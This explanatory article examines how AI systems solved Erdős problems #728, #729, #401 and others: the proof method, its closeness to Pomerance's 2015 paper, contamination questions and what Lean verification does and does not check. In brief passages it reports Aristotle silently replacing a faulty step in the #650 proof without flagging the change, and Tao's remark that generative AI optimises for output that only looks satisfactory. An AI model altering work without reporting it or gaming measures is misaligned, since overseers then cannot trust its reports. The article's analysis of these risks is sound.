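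The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate in probability, limits how often such a count falls far below its average. If the average is μ, the chance that the count is μ/2 or less is at most e^(−μ/8), which is less than 1 in 20,000 when μ is 80. The Lean file contains its own proof of this bound.

The other way for m to fail is for one of m+1, …, m+k to be divisible by an unusually high power of p, which Sothanaphan calls a spike. The highest power of p expected among k consecutive numbers is around k. The proof counts m as bad only if one of the numbers has more than roughly 10 log log M factors of p beyond that. Such spikes are very rare, since a given m + i is a multiple of pʲ for only one m in every pʲ, so each additional factor of p makes a spike p times rarer.

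The proof combines the checks for different primes using the union bound: the proportion of numbers that fail at least one check is no more than the sum of the proportions that fail each check. There are fewer than 2k small primes and two checks for each. Since k is only a multiple of log M, the number of checks grows slowly, while the chance of failing any given check shrinks much faster, so the sum tends to zero. For large enough M, fewer than a third of the numbers between M and 2M have too few carries for some prime, and fewer than a third have a spike, so at least one number has neither fault.

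Such an m passes the test for every small prime p. It has at least a constant times log M/log log M carries, whereas no number among m+1, …, m+k has more than a constant times log log M factors of p, and the number of carries is much larger once M is large enough. To put the gap in the required range, the proof uses a constant c between C₁ and C₂ and sets k to c log M, rounded down. Because n = 2m is at most 4M, log n and log M hardly differ, so k/log n approaches c. Repeating this with larger and larger M gives infinitely many triples.

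The argument never identifies a particular m, although a large m chosen at random would almost certainly work.

The proof uses only standard tools (Kummer's theorem, the Chernoff bound and the union bound), and Sothanaphan compares the overall strategy with earlier work by Erdős and Pomerance. The step that required some insight was keeping k! and noticing that it leaves only one number's factors of p to account for. After that, the margin is wide enough for rough estimates. The proof needs only half the average number of carries and can ignore a tenth of the digits.

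### Larger gaps

Because of this wide margin, the argument also works for the much larger gaps that Tao noticed. The tightest constraint is the union bound for carries, so k can grow only as long as the sum of the failure probabilities keeps shrinking.

Let k be exp(c√(log M)) for a small constant c. There are now at most about k primes to check. In each of their bases, m has at least about √(log M)/c digits, so the chance of too few carries is at most exp(−d√(log M)/c) for some fixed d. If c is small enough, this chance shrinks faster than the number of primes grows, and the argument still works. For comparison, when m is 10¹⁰⁰, log m is about 230, while exp(0.8√(log m)) is about 187,000.

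Sothanaphan later found how large the constant can be, in an appendix that ChatGPT drafted and he edited and checked. For any c below √(log 2), about 0.833, every gap up to exp(c√(log m)) works for almost every m. The improvement comes from counting carries more accurately. The original proof counts only digits large enough to carry on their own, which in base 3 is one digit in three. But a digit can also carry because it receives a carry from the digit to its right, as the 1 in the base-3 number 12 does when the number is doubled. With these included, about half of all positions carry. Pomerance, in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2026), gives a proof for c = 0.8 and notes that any number below √(log 2) would work.

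A heuristic argument by Sothanaphan, which he could not prove, suggests why the method stops there. There are roughly exp(c√(log m)) primes slightly larger than k. For each such prime p, the chance that doubling m in base p produces no carries is about 1/2 per digit, or exp(−(log 2/c)√(log m)) overall. If c is greater than √(log 2), there are enough primes that one of them should be expected to divide (m+k choose k) but not (2m choose m). Pomerance proves a much weaker limit. If every gap up to k is to work for almost every m, then k must grow more slowly than any fixed power of m, such as m^0.01. The true limit could be anywhere between the two.

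### Problems #729 and #401

The same margin settles two more Erdős problems. Sothanaphan shows this by restating the argument as a general theorem. There are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for almost every m and every k up to exp(c₁√(log m)), (2m choose m) has at least c₂ log m/log p more factors of p than (m+k choose k) for each prime p up to 2k, and at least as many for each larger prime. Problem #728 follows immediately, since it only requires (2m choose m) to have at least as many factors of every prime as (m+k choose k).

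Problem #729 removes the extra factorial and allows small primes in the denominator. The question is whether, for every constant C, there are infinitely many triples with a + b greater than n + C log n for which the denominator of n!/(a! × b!), in lowest terms, has only prime factors below some bound that depends only on C. The failed case in the example has this form, since 10!/(8! × 5!) is 3/4 and the only prime in the denominator is 2.

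Without k! contributing factors of p, the surplus also has to cover the factors that k! would have supplied, of which there are at most k/(p − 1). When k is C log m, both the surplus and this bound are multiples of log m, so log m cancels and the surplus is sufficient if c₂/log p is at least C/(p − 1). Since p − 1 grows much faster than log p, this holds for every prime above a bound that depends on C, as #729 requires.

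AI solved #729 on 10 January 2026 and #401 the next day. *Problem #729* (Open-access mathematical research insights), a copy of the entry on Bloom's site, credits Barreto and the forum user Leeham, who used ChatGPT and Aristotle to modify the argument for #728.

Problem #401 is a more precise form of #729. The question is whether a₁! × a₂! can divide the product of n! and n extra copies of each of the first r primes when a₁ + a₂ is greater than n + f(r) log n, for some function f that grows without limit as r does. The triples for #729 work here too. Letting divisibility by n! alone fail at more primes permits a larger C, so f can keep growing. The n extra copies of each prime are far more than necessary, because n! never lacks more than a multiple of log n copies.

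Problem #401, like #728, had to be interpreted. According to Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #401*, the original wording does not make clear whether the triples should exist for infinitely many n or for all large n. Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT, found that the version for all large n is false. If n is one less than a power of p, the (r+1)th prime, then a₁ + a₂ can exceed n by at most 2p, however large n is. Bloom's site adopted the version for infinitely many n because it matches #728 and #729. The proof by Barreto and Leeham uses essentially the same construction as their solution to #729. A tally of problems solved by AI would count three successes in a week, although the three are mathematically close to a single result.

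## Whether the result was already in the literature

Tao wrote that, to the best of the community's knowledge, the existing literature did not contain a solution to #728. An earlier publication can come more or less close to containing one, so it helps to separate four cases:

1. The same theorem is already in print. AI systems found a counterexample that settled #397, for instance. But according to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.
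2. A published theorem implies the result, though perhaps nobody has noticed.
3. No published theorem implies the result, but a published method gives it after small changes.
4. The method itself is new to the subject. Scientific American reports that ChatGPT's later solution to #1196 seems to be an example.

Nobody is known to have stated the theorem for #728 before January 2026. A 2015 paper contains most of the proof, but nobody had adapted its method to this problem.

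### What the searches found

Two searches preceded the proof. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. It found published solutions to several, but #728 is not among the results. On 15 December, a literature review with ChatGPT's DeepResearch mode, which searches the web and compiles a report, found nothing significant on #728. Both searches came before the forum had repaired the question, so they provide little evidence about the version the AI systems eventually solved.

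The forum user KoishiChan searched the literature again after the second proof. Sothanaphan writes that KoishiChan had been highly successful at finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, but found none for #728, though one may still exist. Given that record, the failed search is some evidence that there is no earlier solution. AI had also found at least one of the papers KoishiChan is credited with finding. KoishiChan pointed out the 1977 paper that undid Barreto's claim about #333, but Feng and colleagues report that their team already knew of it because Aletheia had found it.

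People found results close to #728. Erdős had set a related problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968, and the published solutions show that (n+1)(n+2)…(n+k) divides (2n choose n) for almost every n if k is a small enough multiple of log n. This gives the divisibility in #728 for small constants but not for large ones. The result of the AI proof of 4 January, which the forum set aside as partial, was therefore already known.

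More recent papers study how many carries occur when one doubles a number in several bases at once, which is also the central idea of the AI proof. Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt, and later Bloom and Croot, looked for numbers that produce few carries, but #728 requires numbers that produce many. Bloom was thus working on a related question in 2025 and still listed #728 as open.

### Pomerance's 2015 paper

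The closest earlier work is Carl Pomerance's paper on the middle binomial coefficient, (2n choose n). This number is always divisible by n + 1, and Pomerance asked whether the same is true of n + k for some other k. Every other k has infinitely many exceptions, but he proved that for each fixed positive k, n + k divides (2n choose n) for almost every n.

His proof has the same outline as the AI proof. It starts from Kummer's theorem and handles primes of at least 2k by looking at the last digits of n. For smaller primes p, it shows that too few carries and an unusually high power of p dividing n + k are both rare.

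According to Sothanaphan, the AI proof differs from Pomerance's theorem in two ways. It lets k grow with log n instead of fixing k, and it deals with the divisor (m+k choose k) instead of the single number n + k.

The first difference is smaller than it looks. Pomerance remarks that his proof can be amended to cover the whole product (n+1)(n+2)…(n+k), and that k can tend to infinity if it grows slowly enough. He doesn't say how slowly, but his printed estimates are good enough for #728. They show that the number of n up to x for which n + k fails to divide (2n choose n) is at most

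6k² x^(1 − 1/(5 log 2k)) + 2k x^(1 − 1/(5 + 5 log log x)).

Summing this bound over every k from 1 to C log x gives only C log x terms, each smaller than x by a factor that eventually outgrows any power of log x. The total is therefore a vanishing share of the numbers up to x, for any constant C. So for almost every m, each of the numbers m+1, …, m+k divides (2m choose m) separately, even when k is a large multiple of log m.

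A short lemma in the AI proof removes the second difference. It shows that, for each prime p, (m+k choose k) has no more factors of p than some single number among m+1, …, m+k. So if each of those numbers divides (2m choose m), then (m+k choose k) divides it too, which solves #728. Getting from the 2015 paper to the solution takes only this lemma and a sum.

Pomerance even cites the 1975 paper in which Erdős and his co-authors posed the question, though for a result about pairs of primes. He had the method and knew the source, but he had little reason to pursue a question that was posed in passing and has a trivial answer as printed. Number theorists who followed up his paper mostly studied a different question, how often m itself divides (2m choose m). Pomerance reports that Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin eventually found the proportion of such m to be slightly more than 1/11.

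### Pomerance's reply and note

Forum participants asked Pomerance about the AI proof. He replied on 11 January, five days after the AI systems finished it, that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his 2015 argument and adding a lemma. Sothanaphan points out that the AI proof uses the same lemma. The quick reply shows how close the old method was, but Pomerance was answering a question about an existing proof, so it doesn't show that he would have thought of the lemma unprompted.

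He then wrote a note, in a version dated 27 January, that carries out the adaptation. It proves more than the AI systems did:

| Work | Size of k for which (m+k choose k) divides (2m choose m) | Which m |
|---|---|---|
| AI proof, 6 January | About any chosen multiple of log m | Infinitely many |
| Pomerance's note | Every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)) | Almost every m |
| Sothanaphan's appendix | Every k up to exp(c√(log m)), for any c below about 0.833 | Almost every m |

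The AI proof gives a weaker bound because that is what the problem asked for, and its method also reaches the larger gaps that Tao noticed. With the lemma added, Pomerance's 2015 estimates would reach this range too. They work up to about exp(0.25√(log m)), which already exceeds the bound that the AI systems proved.

For the full product, without the division by k!, Pomerance replaces the 2015 condition "slowly enough" with an explicit limit of about 0.721 log m, which Sothanaphan later matched. To improve their counts of carries, Pomerance groups base-3 digits in threes and averages the carries in each group, while Sothanaphan calculates how likely a carry in one position is to cause another in the next.

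Pomerance's note and Sothanaphan's paper influenced each other. Pomerance invites readers to compare the two, and thanks Sothanaphan, Alexeev and Tao for comments and for pointing out errors. The note is good evidence that the 2015 method solves #728, but not an independent discovery.

### Tao's edit of 5 March

Tao added a paragraph to his thread on 5 March 2026. He wrote that in the days after his posts, people had discovered that the methods in the AI results were "very similar" to those in Pomerance's paper, which he dates to 2014. He acknowledged that the new note shows how those methods solve #728. But he maintained that the AI solution was "the first to explicitly address this problem", and repeated that the faulty original wording was part of the reason.

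Tao's first post had already mentioned similar results with similar proofs, so the edit concedes less than it might seem to. In January, however, a reader could take "similar" to mean that the AI systems had worked in a familiar area with familiar tools. By March it was clear that one paper supplied nearly the whole argument. The remaining claim, that the AI solution was the first to address the question, is correct as far as anyone knows. It is also modest, since being first means little if hardly anyone had seen the question in a sensible form.

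Barreto had been blunter several weeks earlier. Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, report that he "stresses that the arguments closely follow prior human arguments". They write that the solutions to #401, #728 and #729 appear to be inspired by Pomerance's work, but their table lists all three as autonomous resolutions. These descriptions are consistent, because an AI can take its ideas from an old paper without anyone helping it during the attempt.

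### Problems whose earlier solutions surfaced quickly

Claims about #333, #897 and #1026 fared worse. In each case, someone found an earlier solution within a day or so of the announcement.

Problem #333 asks whether every sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers can be built from the sums of pairs in a much smaller set. In their 1977 paper, Erdős and Donald Newman proved that most finite sets of a given size cannot be built from such a small set. A routine construction then combines such finite sets into one infinite counterexample. Their theorem therefore implies the answer to #333, though the paper doesn't state it. Aletheia's answer went through Erdős and Newman's argument but cited them only in its last line.

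Feng and colleagues found that this kind of checking was the longest and hardest part of their project. At one point they counted nine of Aletheia's solutions as new and autonomous, but the number fell to five after further searches and private consultation with outside experts. They note that human mathematicians usually duplicate published work less often, and suggest that many of the AI solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. The answer to #1089, for example, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to realise that they had solved an Erdős problem.

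Two months after the proof of #728, Tao still knew of no earlier solution. But Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already discovered all the remaining AI solutions, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they seemed unimportant. This is hard to test because a literature search can't find a result that nobody wrote down.

### The case of #281

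Soon after #728, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in 1980. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The method impressed him less than the fact that the model made no mistakes in the order of limits and quantifiers, as he thought earlier models almost certainly would have.

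The problem starts with an infinite list of step sizes. For each step size, we choose a starting point and mark every number we land on, such as 1, 5, 9 and so on for a step of 4. Suppose that whatever starting points we choose, the unmarked numbers make up a negligible share of all whole numbers. The question is whether some finite part of the list is enough to leave less than, say, 1% unmarked for every choice of starting points.

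KoishiChan then noticed that two old theorems answer this immediately. The first, by the mathematician C. A. Rogers, shows that the marks cover least when each step size marks its own multiples. With steps of 2 and 4, for example, the multiples cover only half the whole numbers, because every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2. If the step of 4 starts at 1 instead, the marks cover three quarters. It is therefore enough to consider multiples. Harold Davenport and Erdős proved the second theorem in 1936. It shows that, for multiples, a long enough finite part of the list covers nearly as much as the whole list.

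Erdős was thus a co-author of one of the theorems that settled his question. The overlooked theorem was Rogers's, which had appeared only in a 1966 book, where it was credited to a private communication. Tao could find only three papers that cited it. Even Pomerance and four other experts, who wrote a well-known paper on a related problem in 2007, did not know of it until a colleague told them. *An analogue of Rogers' theorem on sieving in commutative rings* (Kucheriaviy, 2026) investigates which more general number systems have a version of the theorem.

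Before this discovery, Tao had described #281 as the most unambiguous case. He reclassified it afterwards, but noted that GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, which uses ideas from ergodic theory (the study of the long-run behaviour of systems), was "rather different" from the one in the literature.

The theorem in #728 was new, but the AI's proof largely followed Pomerance's approach. For #281, the AI found a different proof of a theorem that was effectively known. A list that sorts solutions only by whether an earlier result exists will rank #728 higher, but #281 may be the better example of a model coming up with its own argument.

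### Recalling or deriving

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often leave out. Contamination usually means that a test question and its answer were in a model's training data. Tao speaks of a degree, which allows for less clear-cut cases. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it was trained on. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research.

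If no solution to #728 had been published, GPT-5.2 Pro cannot have reproduced one, but it may have adapted the argument in Pomerance's paper. That paper was probably in the training data, since it appeared in a widely read journal and is free on his website. The model may instead have put together a similar argument from standard facts about carries.

The resemblance alone doesn't settle this, because Kummer's theorem is the obvious tool for the problem and much of the outline follows from using it. Someone who had never heard of Pomerance would still have to rule out numbers with too few carries and numbers next to a high power of a small prime.

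The two proofs differ in details that are evidence against simple copying. Pomerance uses the same cutoff for both kinds of exception, so he can compare the two directly. The AI proof uses separate cutoffs and needs an extra lemma to connect them. It also uses the Chernoff bound, while Pomerance counts digit patterns more crudely. But these details come from a Lean proof that Aristotle wrote and then simplified, so they may be weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 Pro found the idea.

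The first of the two attempts left out the factor k!, as Pomerance did when he discussed products in 2015, and the second put it back. This order mildly suggests that the model began with his argument and then extended it, but anyone who tried the simpler problem first would probably have followed the same order.

The model's reasoning during the attempt would be better evidence. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs for the three problems on which it had apparently rediscovered a published solution, and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the source. They could not rule out that it had absorbed the solution in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". When a different internal model solved a stronger version of #75, they had trouble telling from its logs whether it had rediscovered a published argument or plagiarised it. Outsiders have even less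 evidence about GPT-5.2 Pro because, as Tao notes, the inner workings of proprietary models are a corporate secret. Asking the model would not help much, because it has no reliable record of where its ideas came from.

A more decisive experiment would be to train the same model without Pomerance's paper, or anything based on it, and see whether it still solves #728. This would be extremely expensive, and it would be hard to verify that the training data contained no lecture notes or forum posts that use the same argument.

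Choosing new problems makes contamination easier to control. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. Tao reports that, in the second batch, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. The systems cannot have done this by recalling a finished proof, but they could still have adapted methods from other papers, as human mathematicians often do.

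A mathematician who solved #728 by adding a lemma to Pomerance's argument would have done a small but respectable piece of work, and would be expected to cite him. Other people had to connect the AI proof to his argument. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the connection, because Lean does not trace where ideas come from.

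## Why Tao found the rewriting of the proof more interesting than the proof

Most of Tao's thread is about how people turned the Lean code into ordinary prose, which made the AI proof much easier to compare with Pomerance's. In the first post, Tao wrote that he was more interested in "the emerging AI-powered capability to rapidly write and rewrite expositions of the solution" than in the solution itself. In the fifth, he added that even someone who had not devised the argument could now do this.

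Tao's claim is about how quickly a proof can be rewritten and who can rewrite it. Without AI tools, a reader who wanted a different account of a proof had to persuade the author to write one, or master the argument and write it alone. Tao did not say that AI explains mathematics better than people do, or that a proof's explanation matters more than its correctness.

### The successive versions

The text of #728 went through at least six versions in just over three weeks.

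| Version | Date (January 2026) | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro's argument | 5 | The idea, in prose, with some minor errors |
| Aristotle's Lean proof | 6 | Repairs, and enough detail for Lean to check every step |
| Aristotle's second Lean proof, run by Alexeev | 6 | A simpler route to the same theorem |
| Early prose version of the Lean proof | By 7 | Main ideas that a reader could follow, in clumsy prose |
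| Article from a long ChatGPT session | By 7 | Missing explanations and links to existing research |
| Sothanaphan's paper | 27 (revised version) | Proofs checked by hand, a guide to the Lean file, a history and further results |

To turn the Lean file into a paper, Sothanaphan had to reorganise the proof as well as translate it. The file is a long series of small lemmas, arranged so that Lean can check them. The paper has 14 numbered lemmas and a table that shows where each one occurs in the code. The most important lemma leaves only one number's factors of p to account for. Aristotle proved it in the middle of a longer lemma about small primes, so it has no name of its own in the code, and someone who had only the Lean file could easily have missed it. In the paper it is Lemma 4, with its own statement and proof. Pomerance proposed adding this lemma to his old argument.

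Tao judged the article from the ChatGPT session close to the standard of a research paper, and he also contributed to the next version. That version includes his remark that the method allows much larger gaps, along with the exact estimate that limits them, so a reader can check the remark without working through the whole proof again.

Sothanaphan checked everything by hand, to roughly the standard he would want for his own journal submissions. He also rewrote substantial parts himself, so the published text differs from all of ChatGPT's many drafts.

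### Tao's argument

The fifth post draws a general conclusion from this episode. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. Writing even one readable account of a proof takes a lot of time.
2. Mathematicians therefore seldom rework a whole paper. When a referee asks for changes, they may replace the proof of one lemma, but they avoid larger revisions, which are laborious and can easily introduce new errors.
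3. AI can now write and alter mathematical text quickly and reasonably well.
4. Proof assistants such as Lean can verify the informal arguments that AI writes, which guards against new errors.
5. A proof can therefore have many write-ups. One official paper would still meet the highest standards, and looser versions, partly written by AI, could accompany it at whatever level of detail a reader wants.

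Few mathematicians would disagree with the first two steps, which describe how they already work. The third is largely right about drafts. The fourth is the weakest because Lean does not check prose.

### Why mathematicians seldom rewrite papers

Good exposition takes time and brings little credit. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay that Tao cites, blames the profession's obsession with being first to prove a theorem. He quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis says mathematicians know that much of the hard work lies in making sense of existing results, and they complain about this attitude in private but follow it in public. AI makes a second write-up easier without increasing the credit for it, so authors may still not bother, but a reader who wants one can now make it.

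Sothanaphan's paper has a good example of why large revisions are risky. The original proof sets the cutoff for a spike, an unusually high power of a small prime, at roughly 10 log log M factors above the expected number. To show that spikes are rare, it multiplies the number of primes by the worst case for any one of them. This bound is enough when k is a multiple of log M.

For Tao's larger gaps, k grows much faster, and this estimate no longer tends to zero. Sothanaphan therefore raised the cutoff to a multiple of √(log M), but then had to confirm that a typical m still has enough carries to exceed it. In a later appendix, he improved on this by adding up the chances for the individual primes instead of multiplying by the worst case. Spikes are far rarer for larger primes, so the total stays small even with a cutoff of log log M. Changing one quantity in the theorem thus affected an estimate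 several lemmas away, and the first repair turned out to be unnecessary. A forty-page paper could contain dozens of such dependencies, and someone revising it could easily overlook one.

### How much cheaper AI makes it

The dates support Tao's point about how fast rewriting can be. Aristotle finished its proof on 6 January, and by the next day there was an article that Tao considered close to an acceptable standard. The episode also supports the point that someone who didn't devise an argument can rewrite it, since Sothanaphan had not devised this one.

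But the draft took less time to produce than the paper. The version of 27 January came three weeks after the proof and includes a good deal of human checking and rewriting. Although some of that time went on new mathematics rather than exposition, the delay suggests that AI saves more time on a first readable draft than on a text that an author is willing to sign.

Later evidence about the quality of AI exposition is mixed. Tao reports that in the second batch of First Proof, expert referees graded the exposition as well as the mathematics, and the acceptable solutions to seven of the problems needed minor revisions at most. This was better than one would have expected from his January judgement of the #728 article. But in August he wrote that AI texts very often dwell on trivial steps and skim over or even obscure the most interesting ones. Readers get little warning of these flaws because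 the spelling, grammar and formatting are nearly perfect.

Length is another problem. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) solved problem #650 with GPT-5.4 Pro and Aristotle, but wrote the final text of *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* entirely themselves. They found the original proofs too long and cut them by about half.

### What Lean can and cannot check

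Lean only checks code, so if ChatGPT rewrites a paragraph of a proof, Lean cannot verify that the new paragraph is correct, or even that it concerns the same theorem. Somebody has to compare the prose with existing code or formalise the new prose.

Sothanaphan used the first method, and his table of lemmas makes it fairly easy to compare his text with the code, though the two do not match exactly. The paper's theorem explicitly includes the upper limit on a and b that the forum wanted and the existence of infinitely many triples, while the formal statement only implies both. The Lean proof also uses Lemma 9, a lemma about proportions that the paper states but doesn't need because its argument is slightly more direct. Only a mathematician would recognize that these differences are harmless.

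The table also stops at Lemma 14, where the original proof ends, and lists no Lean counterparts for the later theorems in the appendices. Those theorems grew out of the kind of rapid extension Tao had in mind, and the paper relied on Sothanaphan's own checking to catch errors in them.

The second method, formalising the new prose, can miss errors, though it seems safer and an AI system can do the work. For Problem #650, Lean accepted the formalisation even though the prose was wrong.

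The problem starts with a set of m positive whole numbers, the largest of which is L, and an interval of length 2L without its endpoints. The aim is to match as many of the numbers as possible with their own multiples in the interval, using each multiple only once. Erdős asked how many matches are always possible. Van Doorn and his co-authors showed that the answer is 2√m, rounded up, or m if that is smaller. For a set of 100 numbers, this guarantees 20 matches, whereas earlier results had only narrowed the guaranteed number to between 10 and 20.

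The main idea, which came from ChatGPT, is to assign each number in the set two of its multiples, one from each half of the interval. If no two numbers have the same pair, there cannot be too few multiples. With 10 in each half, for example, there are only 100 possible pairs, so 100 numbers need at least 20 multiples between them. The result then follows from this count by a standard theorem about matchings.

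Choosing the pairs takes care when the interval begins at a multiple of L. Suppose the set includes 3, 6 and 15, and the interval runs from 0 to 30. Since 3 divides the midpoint, 15, the natural pair for 3 is the multiples on either side, 12 and 18. But 12 and 18 are also the natural pair for 6. ChatGPT's draft contained a similar mistake, because its rule sometimes gave different numbers the same pair.

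Van Doorn and colleagues gave the draft to Aristotle, which produced a complete Lean proof. They noticed only on a closer reading afterwards that the rule in the draft was wrong. They write that this was worrying, and also confusing because Lean had already accepted the proof. To find out what had happened, they had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics. Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that works. In the example, the new rule gives 3 the pair 9 and 21. The published paper uses Aristotle's rule.

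So the formalisation established that the theorem was true even though the text being formalised contained a false step. Aristotle had also repaired small errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for #728. A system that readily fixes proofs is bad at detecting faults in exposition unless it reports every change. If people relied on it to check many rewritten versions of a paper, it could approve a faulty one.

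Tao's fourth step needs to be weaker. Lean gives everyone a fixed, reliable version of the proof, which a writer can go back to when unsure of a step. This is an advantage over rewriting someone else's paper, which may itself be wrong, but the new text still needs to be compared with the code. In the #650 paper, a tick beside every result with a formal proof shows readers what Lean has checked, but not whether the printed proof uses the same argument.

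### Which parts people should write

Tao wants people to write the essential parts of the official paper, but he could accept a mixture of AI text and Lean code for routine proofs.

In #728 the division between essential and routine parts would be fairly clear. The essential parts are the choice of triples, the effect of keeping k!, and Lemma 4. The bounds that show there are few bad values of m are routine, and a reader who trusts the Lean file could skip them. Sothanaphan's paper doesn't quite follow Tao's preference, since ChatGPT wrote much of it, although Sothanaphan went over all of the text. In the paper on #650, people wrote the routine parts too, which is more than Tao asked for.

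Tailored versions would suit different readers. A student might want the binary and base-3 cases worked out in full, while a specialist might want two paragraphs on how the proof differs from Pomerance's. But the versions could diverge. If someone finds an error in one, it is unclear which others share it, and two people may discuss "the proof" after reading different arguments. Tao's official paper partly solves this problem by giving everyone the same text to cite and correct.

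### Missing context and the helicopter

On his wiki page, Tao also warns that AI solutions may lack the context that surrounds a human one. A mathematician who has spent months on a problem can usually relate the result to earlier work, explain which other approaches failed, and suggest where else the method might apply. A bare proof contains none of this, even if it is correct.

Tao has compared AI solutions to a helicopter ride to a place that people would otherwise have hiked to. The passengers get there, but they don't learn the terrain as hikers do, so they can't show others the route. In mathematics, much of the value of a hard problem comes from what people learn while trying to solve it.

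The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao also compares AI to the car. He likens the journals, conferences and mentoring of mathematics to old, narrow streets built for pedestrians. Cars were faster than anything before them, but they clogged these streets, and the new highways that made fast travel possible brought sprawl and pollution. Human proofs are slow, but they have useful side effects, such as the expertise that researchers build up. The car comparison is more hopeful than the helicopter comparison, because Tao thinks good planning could have preserved the advantages of both walkable towns and towns built for cars.

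Rewriting can restore some of the missing context. Aristotle's Lean proof cited no earlier papers, whereas Sothanaphan's article has a section on related literature that runs from Erdős's 1968 problem to work published in 2025. However, people such as KoishiChan and Tao had to find much of this material before AI tools could quickly fit it into the text.

The rewrites could not show how the AI found the proof. Sothanaphan's appendix on the history of the proof records who ran which system on which day, but not what GPT-5.2 Pro tried before it arrived at the argument, or why it kept k! the second time. A human author could have answered such questions. Tao makes the same complaint more generally in his August essay, where he writes that authors can help readers by describing their insights and false starts, while AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem.

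### From exposition to digestion

During 2026 Tao's attention shifted from how quickly people could write up a proof to whether anyone would read it. In a post that followed the solution of #1196 that spring, he divided mathematical problem solving into generating, verifying and digesting proofs, and wrote that generation was outpacing the other two. He had seen an early sign of this in the first round of First Proof, which produced more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check. By then the Erdős site had a backlog of nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions awaiting assessment.

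Tao develops this idea in his congress essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics at a reasonable cost, then asks what mathematicians want from their subject. His partial list of goals includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation, sustaining a community and creating works of lasting beauty.

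In the past these goals tended to advance together. A hard problem might lead to a new technique, which attracted researchers, who trained students and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a measure of overall progress. Tao fears that this will stop working because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. He argues that generative AI makes this more likely because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. He adds that AI companies have financial reasons to pursue achievements that are easy to advertise.

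He then takes problem solving as a test case and revises its goal several times. A goal of solving as many problems as possible would reward wrong proofs, so the solutions must also be verified. But a proof can pass verification without anybody understanding it. The Erdős site already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to vouch for them. The goal must therefore include clear communication. It must also include other mathematicians digesting and accepting the result. Finally, the result should enter the standard theory of the subject in its most natural form, with the right proof instead of the first one.

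The resulting process has five stages: generation, verification, exposition, acceptance by the community, and what Tao calls canonicalisation. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he told the congress that AI is already pretty good at the first two. He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. Canonicalisation also produced much of the training data for AI models, which includes the textbooks and theories that earlier generations refined.

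Problem #728 passed through the first three stages within days. It also made some progress on the fourth, since Pomerance incorporated the result into his own research and Sothanaphan found a general theorem behind three separate problems. That is a respectable record for a question hardly anyone had considered before January, and much of that progress was due to the readable text.

Tao's view of AI exposition had also become more complicated. In January he found an early draft clunky, but in August he warned that a proof can be too polished. When people write, they usually leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that has clearly been revised several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it shows readers where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy may be pleasant to read but hard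 to learn from. His example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with notes he wrote when he was younger and very frustrated. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

The example is only partly convincing. Tao is an exceptional reader, and people who gave up on Bourgain's papers are unlikely to say the difficulty helped them. Some friction in human papers also comes from haste or poor writing, and readers can't always tell it from the useful kind. A reader could also ask an AI tool to mark the difficult steps, but the tool would have to identify which steps people find difficult, and its tendency to dwell on trivialities suggests that it often can't.

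Acceptance depends on human editors and referees, most of them unpaid. Tao would allow AI to filter out submissions with missing references or incoherent writing, but not to replace referees. Otherwise he expects a backlog at every stage, as proofs accumulate faster than people can check, explain or review them, or work them into the theory. He proposes giving less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest proofs, which is close to what Bessis wants. He suggests starting with the Leiden Declaration, a set of 23 recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026.

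Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on it at expert level. In his view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. By this standard, the Lean file of 6 January did not complete the work on #728, however certain the theorem was, because somebody still had to understand the argument well enough to present it.

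Tao still uses AI for the kind of rewriting he described in January. The essay's acknowledgements say that AI helped convert his lecture slides into a paper, which is a small case of rewriting one exposition as another. Tao wrote the slides and checked the result himself, so this case avoids most of the difficulties above.

### The declaration of September 2026

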